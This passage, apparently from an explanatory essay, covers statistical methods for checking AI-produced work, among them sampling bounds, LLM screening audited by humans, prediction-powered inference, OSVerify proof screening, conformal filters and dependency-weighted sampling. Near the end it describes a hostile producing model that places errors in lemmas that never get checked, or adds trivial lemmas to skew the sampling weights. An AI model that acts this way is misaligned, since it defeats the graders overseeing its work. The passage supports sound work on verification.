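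The main example is a conference schedule with ten sessions. The claim that it has no conflicts consists of 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If one requirement fails, a random draw selects it with probability 1/100. An organizer who carries out 90% of checks correctly therefore has a 0.9% chance of exposing the conflict with each check. To keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule at 5%, she needs 332 passed checks. If she draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and follows her own suspicions in the others, she needs 1,663, because the rounds guided by suspicion don't count toward the guarantee.

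The number exceeds 100 partly because she may draw the same requirement more than once. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking all 100 requirements once would be enough if nobody made mistakes. At 90% reliability, one pass would still miss a single conflict up to 10% of the time. Two passes would take 200 checks and miss it at most 1% of the time, if she is still 90% reliable on a conflict she has already missed once.

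Adding checks also weakens the guarantee that a correct schedule will be accepted. If the model always answers adequately and each check is 90% reliable, the second theorem guarantees a good schedule an 81% chance of acceptance after two checks, 12% after 20, and practically zero after 332. These are worst-case figures because they treat every mistake as one that could cause a rejection. An organizer who sometimes overlooks conflicts but never imagines them would accept every good schedule. Without assuming she never imagines conflicts, guaranteeing 80% acceptance would require her to make a mistake in no more than about one check in 1,340.

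The first target therefore sets a minimum number of checks and the second a maximum. When each check is strong, a range of numbers meets both targets. In one of the paper's examples, a correctly executed check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, and the verifier's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with each round. Any number of checks from two to 11 then keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%. For the schedule, no number of checks meets both targets at 90% reliability.

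The alternative is one large check of the whole claim. It misses nothing if she does it correctly, but it is harder, so she is more likely to make a mistake. Smaller checks are easier, and a false claim is accepted only if it passes all of them. But a true claim must pass them all too, so a single mistake can lead her to reject it, and she has less time for each check.

Zhang and colleagues compare one large check of a matrix multiplication with five small checks that take the same total effort, aiming for a 5% risk of accepting a wrong result. Under their formula for human reliability, the large check has a 6.2% risk, which is above the target. The five small checks have a 3.3% risk and accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. But when they halve the assumed mental load of the large check, its risk falls to 3.4% and it accepts a correct result at least 97% of the time. The choice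 therefore depends on how often people make mistakes in checks of each size, and the researchers assume those rates instead of measuring them.

Measuring them would be difficult, because the first theorem needs a minimum that holds in every situation, including when a model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. An average success rate across many people and tasks doesn't establish such a minimum.

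The paper's simulations use a second language model as the verifier instead of a human. This model doesn't follow the prescribed checks or use the threshold, so the results can't confirm the theorems. They do show how much a checker's value depends on the difficulty of the work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of a larger model's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only cases where the larger model never changed its answer. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with the same pair of models, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

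## Machine screening of every unit with a human sample on top

A language model that often grades wrongly can still be useful, because it can read every unit of an artifact and flag suspect ones for a person to check. This screening usually finds far more errors than a random sample that takes the same human effort, but it doesn't by itself bound the errors that remain.

### Searching for errors and sampling for them

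All the limits calculated so far follow from the fact that a simple random sample gives every unit the same known chance of selection. In a *directed search*, the checker looks where she expects errors. Nobody knows how likely she is to find a given wrong unit this way, so if she finds 40 errors, there could be two left or 2,000.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. In papers from the NeurIPS conference, the checker flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. If 83% of those 5.9 are real and the checker finds every mistake, the average 2025 paper has 4.9 mistakes. If it finds only half of them, the average is 9.8. We can't tell from the expert review which estimate is closer,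 because the experts reviewed only what the checker flagged.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. That model is now old, but the inconsistency between runs is still a useful warning. Models rarely found the same errors again across eight runs, so one search that finds nothing may be a poor guide to what the next would find.

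### Auditing what the screen passed

A grader can get a limit back by drawing a random sample from the units that the screen passed. Suppose a model reads a report of 10,000 claims, flags 600 and passes 9,400. A person checks all 600 flagged claims and corrects the wrong ones. She then draws 300 of the 9,400 passed claims at random and finds them all correct. By the rule of three, at most 1% of the passed claims are wrong, so up to about 94 wrong claims may remain in the report. (The exact limit is 91.)

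Suppose the report began with 250 wrong claims, and the model flagged 240 of them along with 360 correct ones. The person has removed 240 errors with 900 checks. Checking 900 claims drawn at random from the whole report would have found only about 22 errors, though it would have given her a good estimate of the original error rate.

The audit also shows how well the screen worked on this report. She confirmed 240 errors and can be 95% confident that no more than about 94 remain, so the model caught at least about 72% of all the errors. This assumes that she judged every claim correctly.

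If one fatal claim slipped past the model, her 300 checks had only a 3.2% chance of finding it. Protection against a single fatal error comes almost entirely from the screen. In the running example, suppose a model flags 20 of the 400 steps, and the reader spends her 59 checks on those 20 and on 39 random steps from the other 380. If the model has an 80% chance of flagging the fatal step, her chance of finding it is

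80% + 20% × 39/380 = 82%

With 59 random steps it was 15%. If she gave the argument even odds of being sound beforehand, finding no errors now raises her confidence to 85%, instead of 54%. But the limit on the error rate is slightly weaker, since up to 26 steps could be wrong instead of 18.

The 80% is an assumption, and 39 correct steps provide almost no evidence for it. But the screen doesn't have to be that good to be worth using. If it flagged the fatal step only 10% of the time, her chance of finding it would still be 19%.

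Lawyers have used this kind of audit for years. A company in a lawsuit may have to hand over all relevant documents, and it uses search terms or software to find them. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and the paper says the field developed an odd fixation on that sample size.

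The law firm Sidley describes an elusion test in a patent dispute over cooling fans worn around the neck. The sample came from the *null set*, the documents that matched no search term or that reviewers had judged irrelevant. According to the decision on FindLaw, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones. That rate is less than 0.1%, but it implies about 490 missed documents in the whole set, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,550.

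Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the company had already found. The search's *recall*, the share of all relevant documents it caught, would be about 75% if it had found 1,500 and 97% if it had found 15,000. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already coded. For the 10,000 claims, that would mean having a second person recheck some of the flagged claims that the first one confirmed or dismissed.

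Teams in these reviews commonly repeat the test until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes teams that stop if a sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise they use the sample to train the software further, continue the review and draw another sample. Repeating the test makes them more likely to stop on a lucky sample. As with an artifact that someone resubmits until it passes, the grader has to divide her 5% risk among the attempts.

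### Correcting the model's count

The elusion test bounds the number of errors left after someone has dealt with the flagged units. A grader who wants the original error rate, perhaps to compare two models, can use *prediction-powered inference*. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) credits this method to Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced it in *Science*.

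The model grades every unit, and a person grades a random subset, including units the model passed. The estimate is

error rate = share flagged overall − (share flagged in subset − share wrong in subset)

The term in parentheses measures how much the model overstates the error rate in the subset, and the formula subtracts it from the model's estimate for the whole artifact.

Suppose the model flags 24% of 10,000 claims. A person checks 300 at random and finds 60 wrong, or 20%. Among the same 300, the model flagged 54 of the wrong claims and 15 correct ones, a total of 69, or 23%. The model overstated the rate by three points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 24% − 3%, or 21%. Its standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the human sample alone. Without the model, the person would have needed about 670 checks to be as precise.

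*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any sample size. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimate doesn't require the model's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. The units that humans check come from the artifact itself, so the grader needn't assume the model errs as often here as on an earlier test.

This matters because model judges are easy to bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that many of these severely affected most judges. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the example verdicts in a judge's prompt. When most examples were acceptances, the judge accepted too many answers, which inflated the measured accuracy on a set of questions about videos by 26.8 percentage points. An equal skew toward rejection had no such effect.

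Prediction-powered inference removes even a large bias from the average, as long as the same judge with the same prompt grades both the artifact and the subset. It doesn't correct the verdict on any single unit or ensure that the judge is fair to each kind of text. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses the fairness problem by adjusting a judge's confidence for many groups at once, such as answers written by models from the judge's own family.

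The model doesn't always save human labels. Let d be the share of units on which the model and the person disagree, b the difference between the share flagged and the share wrong, and θ the true error rate. When the model grades every unit, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* implies that it saves labels if

d − b² < θ(1 − θ)

In the example, the left side is about 0.07 and the right side 0.16. When errors are rare, the condition roughly means that the model must disagree with the person less often than units are wrong. The screen that flagged 600 of 10,000 claims does not meet this condition. It agrees with the person on 96.3% of claims, but its 370 mistakes outnumber the 250 wrong claims. With its verdicts, she would need about 430 checks to match the precision of 300 checks without them.

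A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's verdicts by a weight between zero and one, which is near zero when the model adds nothing. With a weight of 0.4, 300 human checks in this example would give an estimate about as precise as 470 checks without the model. But the grader has to estimate the weight from the same 300 checks, which would contain only seven or eight wrong claims on average.

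*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites research finding that, with very few human labels, the basic method can do worse than ignoring the model. The paper's software therefore requires at least 15 labels. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, its tests kept false positives close to the intended rate, even with several biases at once. But if 2.5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 15 will miss all the wrong ones 68% of the time, so a good artifact needs far more than 15 labels.

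### Screening proofs for expert review

Sometimes the screen is used to choose which whole solutions an expert will read. If valid solutions are rare, discarding one may be worse than having the expert read several wrong ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation called OSVerify. It limits the share of valid solutions that may be rejected and is designed to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

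OSVerify works in three steps:

1. A model called the proposer splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again. It looks for errors in the whole and in every part, always with the full solution in view.
2. A second model, the validator, takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.
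3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any of its proposed errors received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

False alarms from the proposer are acceptable because the validator examines each one. Nie and colleagues expected a model to find it easier to judge a specific alleged error than to search a whole solution for one.

Nie and colleagues tested the method on three sets of solutions with known verdicts, using fairly weak models to imitate work that is beyond the checker. Putnam100 has 50 valid and 58 wrong solutions to problems from an American undergraduate competition. Hard2Verify, the mostly olympiad-level set by Pandit and colleagues, has 37 valid and 163 wrong ones. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 wrong solutions to research problems. For comparison, the same model also judged each whole solution 16 times, and a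 vote decided the verdict.

The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| gpt-5-mini, voting | 58% | 83% | 43% |
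| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

On Putnam100 with gpt-oss-120b, voting let through 62% of wrong solutions and OSVerify 30%, so about half as many reached the reviewers. Averaged over the three sets, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b let through 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting. The reduction was 57% when the validator had extra training in telling serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. For gpt-5-mini, which was already better at voting, the reduction was about 35%.

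Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't close the gap and left the voting method's rejection rate at about 40% on Putnam100 and 36% on FirstProof-Eval.

In their main results, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they measured performance on, which favors every method with an adjustable threshold. They also ran a fairer test on Putnam100, with a threshold set on 100 other valid solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Voting rejected nothing in this test, while OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. OSVerify's false rejection rate was therefore 4%, but with so few valid solutions the true rate could be as high as 12%.

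The known verdicts weren't perfect either. When the researchers re-examined Hard2Verify, they reclassified five of its 42 valid solutions as wrong, even though mathematicians had approved every step of those five.

The amount of reading OSVerify saves depends on the share of solutions that are valid. If one in 20 is valid, an expert without a screen reads 20 solutions for each valid one. At the FirstProof-Eval rates for gpt-oss-120b, that falls to about 14 with voting and nine with OSVerify. Roughly eight of those nine are still wrong, so a pass from OSVerify is a reason for an expert to read a proof, but not a reason to rely on it before then.

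### Eleven preprints with mistakes

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revisions. In another paper, on a conjecture in number theory, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

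The 11 out of 11 result does not give an error rate for OpenAI's mathematics, because Nie and colleagues neither name the preprints nor explain how they picked them, saying only that each claims to solve a central problem. If the 11 were a random sample of the 722 manuscripts released in October, they would show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the manuscripts contain such a mistake. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI had already published ten other results by early September, so the preprints may not belong to the October release.

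The 11 preprints and the 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or repaired within days therefore can't be used to estimate an error rate for the release. Even a sound rate for the 722 manuscripts would not describe the model's work in general, because OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. To estimate the release's error rate, experts would have to read manuscripts drawn at random from the full list. OSVerify could help them find mistakes, but they would still have to read the manuscripts it passed.

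### Filtering by calibrated scores

Other screens use *conformal* methods, which provide their own statistical guarantee by comparing a new response with earlier ones whose quality is known. Suppose a grader has 99 earlier responses that were wrong, each with a confidence score from a model. She keeps a new response only if at most four of the 99 scored as high or higher. If the new response is also wrong and comes from the same kind of source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it will rank in the top five and get through at most 5% of the time.

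The 5% is the share of wrong responses that the filter keeps, not the share of kept responses that are wrong. If half of all responses are wrong and the filter keeps 5% of the wrong ones and 30% of the correct ones, about 14% of what it keeps is wrong.

She also has to choose the 5% before she sees the results. Dhillon, Pandeva and Curth give an example in which the filter keeps the same responses at any tolerance from 1% to 100%. A user who notices this will want to claim the 1% guarantee, but the guarantee is invalid if she chooses the tolerance after seeing the results. Their *e-scores* let her choose it afterward. The scores rely on e-values, which work like T in the election audit. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the response is wrong.

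Suppose the user keeps a response only if its e-value is at least 1/α, where α is her tolerance. Count each wrong response she keeps as a loss of 1/α and everything else as zero. The loss never exceeds the e-value, whichever α she picks, so it also averages at most 1. A wrong response kept at a tolerance of 1% is a loss of 100, and one kept at 5% is a loss of 20, so she gains nothing by claiming a stricter tolerance after the fact.

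E-scores can also grade part of a response. Dhillon and colleagues give an example of a five-step mathematical answer that goes wrong in the third step, and they score the answer up to each step separately. A reader can use such scores to decide where to start checking.

Both guarantees are averages over many similar cases. Suppose 90% of wrong responses are on ordinary topics, where the filter lets 1% through, and 10% are on a difficult topic, where it lets 41% through. The overall rate is the guaranteed 5%, but the rate for a user who asks only about the difficult topic is about eight times as high. If the producer switches to a new model, even the average may no longer hold, because the old responses no longer represent the new ones. Likewise, the threshold that Nie and colleagues set on 100 Putnam solutions limits false rejections for similar competition problems, but not for research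 papers.

A random sample from the artifact itself can be used to bound its errors whether or not the artifact resembles earlier work. If a filter keeps 380 of the 400 steps, the reader can learn from its record how such filters usually perform. But to bound the number of wrong steps among these 380, she has to check a random sample of them herself.

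## Weighting the sample by what depends on each part

A random sample can give units different chances of selection, as long as the grader knows each unit's chance. She can therefore sample the important parts of an artifact more heavily and still calculate an error bound, if she can say beforehand how important each part is.

A unit's *criticality* is how much of the artifact's value is lost if that unit is wrong. For a ledger entry, this is roughly its dollar amount, and financial auditors have long weighted their samples by that amount.

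### Every dollar is a unit

An auditor who draws ledger entries at random is as likely to check one for $20 as one for $20,000. In *monetary-unit sampling*, she draws dollars instead and checks the entry each dollar belongs to. If the ledger totals $1 million and she draws 60 dollars, she has a 70% chance of checking a given $20,000 entry and about a 0.1% chance of checking a given $20 entry.

Suppose no entry is too low, and none is too high by more than its recorded amount. If the ledger is overstated by D dollars in total, the recorded amounts of the wrong entries must add up to at least D dollars, so each draw has at least a D/1,000,000 chance of picking one. By the formula for a clean sample, 60 clean draws limit the overstatement to 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%, of the recorded total with 95% confidence. That is $48,700, or about $50,000 by the rule of three.

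*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* credits the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton and presented it to statisticians in 1963. Ordinary survey formulas work badly on ledgers because most entries contain no error. In one simulation, the auditor checked 100 entries from a ledger in which 1% were overstated. The true error exceeded the upper limit of the 95% interval 49% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

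Entries can also be partly wrong. If one of the 60 draws hits an entirely fictitious entry, the limit rises to $76,600. If it instead hits an entry that is 25% too high, the widely used *Stringer bound* adds only a quarter of that increase, giving a limit of $55,700. Likewise, a lemma that fails in one rare case may invalidate only some of the theorems that use it.

Auditors often select entries at fixed intervals along the running total, here every $16,667, so they are certain to check any entry larger than that. They have to examine entries recorded at zero separately, because those contain no dollars to draw. An entry recorded at $10 that should be $10,000 is also very unlikely to be drawn. The method is therefore much better at finding overstatements than omissions.

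### Finding out what depends on a lemma

Texts and programs don't come with dollar amounts, but a grader can often calculate criticality from a *dependency graph*, which shows which parts rely on which others. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) defines one Lean item as directly dependent on another if the second item's name appears in the first's statement or proof. A grader can follow these links from a theorem to find everything it depends on, or backward from a lemma to find everything that depends on it.

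Suppose a model writes a paper with eight lemmas and ten final theorems. Each theorem follows in a line or two from the lemmas it uses, so the grader only needs to check the lemmas.

| Lemma | Used directly by | Lemmas and theorems downstream | Theorems lost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lemmas B and C | 17 | 10 |
| B | Lemmas D and F, theorems 4 and 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | Lemmas E, G and H, theorem 10 | 8 | 5 |
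| D | Theorems 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | Theorems 6 and 7 | 2 | 2 |
| F | Theorem 3 | 1 | 1 |
| G | Theorem 8 | 1 | 1 |
| H | Theorem 9 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are both possible measures of criticality. The downstream count is easier to compute, but it depends on how finely the model divides the work. If the model split lemma D into six small lemmas, the counts for A and B would each rise by five, although no more theorems would depend on them. The last column doesn't have this problem, so its values are the weights used here. The grader can give more points to theorems that matter more.

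Software tools use similar measures. *CAPE* (2026), which ranks security flaws, computes a component's *impact radius*, the share of a program's entry points with a path to it. It also computes several measures of the component's centrality in the network, and these can differ sharply. In its example, two components have an impact radius of 100% but score close to zero on one measure of overall influence. The impact radius is the better guide for grading because it shows how many of the program's uses a fault could affect.

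### Drawing in proportion to weight

Once every unit has a weight, the grader can sample as the auditor does, drawing unit i with probability w_i/W, where w_i is the unit's weight and W is the sum of all weights. The chance of picking a wrong unit on any draw is the wrong units' share of the total weight. So after n draws that find no errors, the usual limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) applies to the criticality-weighted error rate instead of the plain one.

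Suppose the 400-step argument supported 50 separate results instead of one conclusion. All 50 results depend on the same 20 steps, and only one result depends on each of the other 380. The total weight is 20 × 50 + 380, or 1,380. The table compares four ways to spend about ten hours of reading, assuming the reader finds no errors.

| What she reads | Results that could still fail, at 95% confidence |
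|---|---|
| 59 random steps | All 50 |
| 150 draws in proportion to weight, about 59 different steps | 27 |
| All 20 shared steps and 39 random others | 26 |
| Five random results, with every step they need | 21 |

With plain random sampling, up to 18 steps could be wrong, and one wrong shared step is enough to lose everything. The 150 weighted draws limit the total weight of wrong steps to 2.0%, or 27 of the 1,380. A shared step weighs 50, so this limit also rules out an error in any shared step. Reading all 20 shared steps rules out such errors with certainty and takes no more time.

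But the 380 lighter steps remain a problem, because 26 errors among them could spoil 26 different results. She does slightly better by sampling results instead of steps, since she only has to read the shared steps once.

The reader can also use unequal chances to estimate how many errors there are. If π_i is the chance that her plan selects unit i, and y_i is the loss from it (zero if it is correct), the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of the total loss is

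estimate = sum of y_i/π_i over the units in the sample

A unit with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it appears, so on average each unit contributes its own loss. Under the plan in the third row, a shared step counts once and any other step counts 380/39, or about 9.7, times. If she finds one wrong step of each kind, she estimates 10.7 wrong steps in total. When the chances are proportional to the weights, every wrong unit in the sample adds the same amount to the estimated loss, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample. The method fails if some units have no chance of selection.

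The reader can also put a limit on the error without statistics. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) points out that the misstated share of a ledger can't exceed the share the auditor has found to be misstated plus the share she hasn't checked. After reading the 20 shared steps and 39 others without finding an error, the reader knows for certain that at most 25% of the weight is wrong.

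In *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008), Stark noted that auditors could likewise sample precincts in proportion to the largest error each might contain, but the audit laws at the time provided only for simple or stratified random samples.

### Guarding against the worst single error

Weighted draws limit the total damage. A grader who fears one serious error may instead want to limit the largest expected loss from it, wherever it is. Suppose she can check three of the eight lemmas in the paper and recognizes any error she reads.

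If she checks lemma i with probability x_i, an error there costs w_i × (1 − x_i) theorems on average. To keep this at or below some level c, she needs

x_i = 1 − c/w_i if w_i is greater than c, and x_i = 0 otherwise

The probabilities have to add up to the number of checks, b. A lower c is better but requires more checks, so the best achievable c uses exactly b.

The weights are 10, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. If c is between 1 and 2, only the first five lemmas need checks, and their probabilities add up to

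5 − c × (1/10 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 5 − 1.5c

Setting this equal to 3 gives c = 1.33. She should check lemma A 87% of the time, B and C 73% each, D and E 33% each, and never check F, G or H.

| Plan with three checks | Expected loss if the error is in the worst place | Average if it is equally likely to be in any lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Three lemmas at random | 6.25 | 2.11 |
| In proportion to weight | 2.06 | 1.23 |
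| Always the three heaviest | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Worst-case plan | 1.33 | 1.21 |

If errors are accidents and equally likely in every lemma, she should read A, B and C. But then an error in D or E always goes undetected. The worst-case plan protects against this by sometimes reading D or E instead of a heavier lemma, and she loses about a third of a theorem on average by following it.

To carry out the plan, she can lay the five probabilities end to end on a line of length 3. Lemma A takes up 0 to 0.87, B runs to 1.60, C to 2.33, D to 2.67 and E to 3. She picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.5, and checks the lemmas at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which are A, B and D. This method selects each lemma with the right probability and never selects one twice. When one check covers several units, finding such a draw can be harder. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) therefore adds constraints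 to ensure that a draw can produce the probabilities.

If the checker recognizes only 80% of errors, an error in lemma A causes an expected loss of 2 theorems even if she always reads A. The worst case is therefore at least 2 if she reads each lemma at most once. An independent second reading of A would be more useful than a first reading of F.

### If the producer plays against the checker

The same allocation solves a game in which an opponent chooses where to put the error. Inspection games model an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to arms-control research in the 1960s. According to *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025), the related security games have guided patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and the screening of more than 800 million US air passengers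 a year.

In the lemma example, the producer gains what the grader loses. An error in any of lemmas A to E gains the producer 1.33 theorems on average, and one in F, G or H gains only 1, so the producer can't average more than 1.33 wherever it places the error. The grader can therefore announce her weights and probabilities without helping the producer gain more. *Audit Games* (2013) recommends designing audits on the assumption that the audited party knows the method, just as cryptographers assume that attackers know the algorithm.

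As with any sample, the draw itself must still be kept secret. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) discusses ticket inspectors in Munich whose fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

Penalties reduce the amount of checking needed. A passenger who thinks only of money is indifferent between paying and dodging when the fine times the chance of inspection equals the fare. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, that chance is 5%. *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) gives the general rule, which sets the probability of guarding a target at

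(R − M) / (R − P)

where R is what the attacker gains if the target is unguarded, P is what he gets if it is guarded, and M is his expected gain under the plan. If getting caught costs him nothing, P is zero and the rule becomes 1 − c/w. But if a detected error costs the producer as much as ten theorems are worth, P is −10, and an average of 1.8 checks is enough to make any single planted error unprofitable.

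A penalty deters only deliberate errors. It won't prevent a model's honest mistakes unless developers also use it in training. The limit of 1.33 theorems doesn't depend on deterrence, so it holds for both accidental and deliberate errors.

### When every step is needed

In the original 400-step argument, one conclusion depends on every step, so all the weights are equal and both plans select each step with probability 59/400. Both miss a fatal step 85% of the time, as plain random sampling does. Some steps may be more likely than others to contain errors, but a dependency graph doesn't show which.

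Weighting each step by the number of later steps that depend on it would make matters worse. If the argument is a single chain of 400 steps, 399 steps depend on the first and none depend on the last. A grader who used these weights would never read the last step, although an error there would invalidate the argument as much as an error in any other step.

Alternative routes cause the opposite problem. *From Sorry to QED* (2026) explains that an ordinary graph can't distinguish premises that are all required from alternative ways to prove the same claim. If a theorem has two independent proofs, an ordinary graph makes the lemmas in both look essential, although either proof is enough. The paper therefore draws each inference as a single link from all its premises. A grader can then remove a lemma and see which theorems still have a complete proof. Two lemmas may have no weight separately but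 a large weight together, which a single number for each lemma can't express.

How much weighting helps thus depends on how uneven the graph is, and software graphs can be very uneven. *Assay* (2026), which uses dependencies to decide how much review a change needs, measured the share of modules that a change to one module can reach. In the web framework Axum, the median was 1.1%, but the 90th percentile was 91.1%, because almost everything else depends on a few modules.

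Proofs about programs can also have this structure. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a set of 111 lemmas and theorems about merging intervals. Ten of its 56 target theorems need no helper lemma, while the others depend on up to six layers of earlier results. A grader who wants to trust all 56 could save much of her effort by starting with the lemmas that many targets share. If she wants to trust only one target, she needs every result it depends on, so the weights are equal again.

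### Two tools that rank by dependency

*Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programs with formal correctness proofs. Such proofs often rest on unproved assumptions, such as how an outside library behaves. The paper's tool finds everything that each proved property relies on and calculates what share of it is not an assumption. It then averages these shares over the whole project and ranks the assumptions by how much proving each one would raise the average.

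In one small program that sums the whole numbers from 1 to n, the final result relies on an assumption in the middle of the code, but no part of the proof uses the stated condition that n is at most 1,000. A reviewer with little time should look at the assumption first.

The researchers tested the tool's graphs on 18 small programs whose true dependencies they had worked out by hand. The tool found every real dependency, and 84% of the dependencies it reported were real for one programming language and 81% for the other. The false ones waste some of a reviewer's time, but missing a real dependency could hide a critical assumption.

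They also simulated verification work on four completed projects, with and without mistakes in the specifications. Following the ranking produced faster early progress than working through the program from the top down or the bottom up. But they measured progress with the same score that the ranking is designed to raise, which favors their method. The simulations don't show whether a reviewer who follows the ranking finds more faults per hour.

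*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses a dependency graph to decide which parts of a Lean project people must read. Lean checks the proofs, but it can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean can treat 3/2 as division between whole numbers, so someone who tries to write that 3/2 equals 1.5 may end up with a true statement that 3/2 equals 1. A person therefore has to review the theorem's statement and every definition that affects its meaning, but not the lemmas that appear only in its proof.

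| Project | Average reduction in items to review |
|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% |
| Carleson's theorem | 96% |
| Brownian motion | 94% |
| Physics library | 69% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, six milestones | 60% |
| Digital signature security | 27% |

For the main theorem on Brownian motion, the number of items fell from 227 to 14, so a reviewer can read them all instead of sampling. The reduction is small in the last project because its theorems depend mostly on definitions, which people still have to read. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not measure review time. The tool treats Lean's standard library and its main mathematics library as correct.

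Both tools rely on software that checks the logic and records what each proof uses. For an argument in ordinary prose, someone first has to work out the dependency graph, and mistakes in it affect the whole sampling plan.

### Missing links and hostile producers

Suppose the graph of the eight lemmas omits some links and all ten theorems actually depend on lemma F. The worst-case plan gives F a weight of 1 and never checks it. An error in F would then invalidate the proofs of all ten theorems, a loss of 10, although the grader believes her expected loss is at most 1.33. Checking three lemmas at random would include F 37.5% of the time and lower the expected loss to 6.25, so a wrong graph can be worse than no graph.

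Dependencies between parts are easy to miss. Brugger and colleagues give the example of a method that assumes a data structure is always in order. This is true only if every operation on the structure preserves the order, so an unproved assumption about one operation can undermine the method even if the method never calls that operation. *Assay* warns that graphs built from a program's import statements miss modules the program loads at runtime.

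As a precaution, the grader can reserve some checks for a plain random draw. If she uses two checks for the worst-case plan and draws the third from all eight lemmas, her largest expected loss rises from 1.33 to 1.75 when the graph is right, and falls only from 10 to 8.75 when the graph has missed the importance of F. But every lemma now has some chance of selection, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator requires. In a long artifact, the random checks can also help her judge the graph, because she can compare what each unit she reads actually uses with what the graph shows. If many links are missing, she shouldn't rely on the weights.

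A producer who knows the plan can't gain more than 1.33 theorems from a single error, but that limit doesn't cover several errors together. Lemmas F, G and H are never checked, so an error in each would invalidate three theorems with no risk of detection. The reserved random check would find one of the three errors 37.5% of the time.

The producer can also manipulate the weights. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting one line of code as several interdependent lines can improve a project's score without changing what the program does. In the paper with eight lemmas, the model could add a harmless lemma with ten trivial corollaries. The new lemma would have the same weight as lemma A, so the grader would use some of her checks on it, and the worst expected loss would rise from 1.33 theorems to 1.88. To prevent this, the grader has to decide which results matter before she calculates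 the weights, and give the trivial corollaries no weight.

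## Checking a sample of the claims in a report

A research report in ordinary prose has no numbered steps and no record of which statements depend on which, so a grader has to split it into a list of units before she can sample it. The usual unit is the *atomic claim*, a short statement that contains one piece of information and can be checked on its own. A text's *factual precision* is the share of its atomic claims that the evidence supports.

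### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Suppose the market study with 600 claims contains this paragraph about an invented country:

> Norland sold 48,000 electric bicycles in 2025, twice as many as in 2023. Sales rose because the government introduced a €500 subsidy in 2024. The new models are a joy to ride. If the subsidy ends, sales could fall by 30%.

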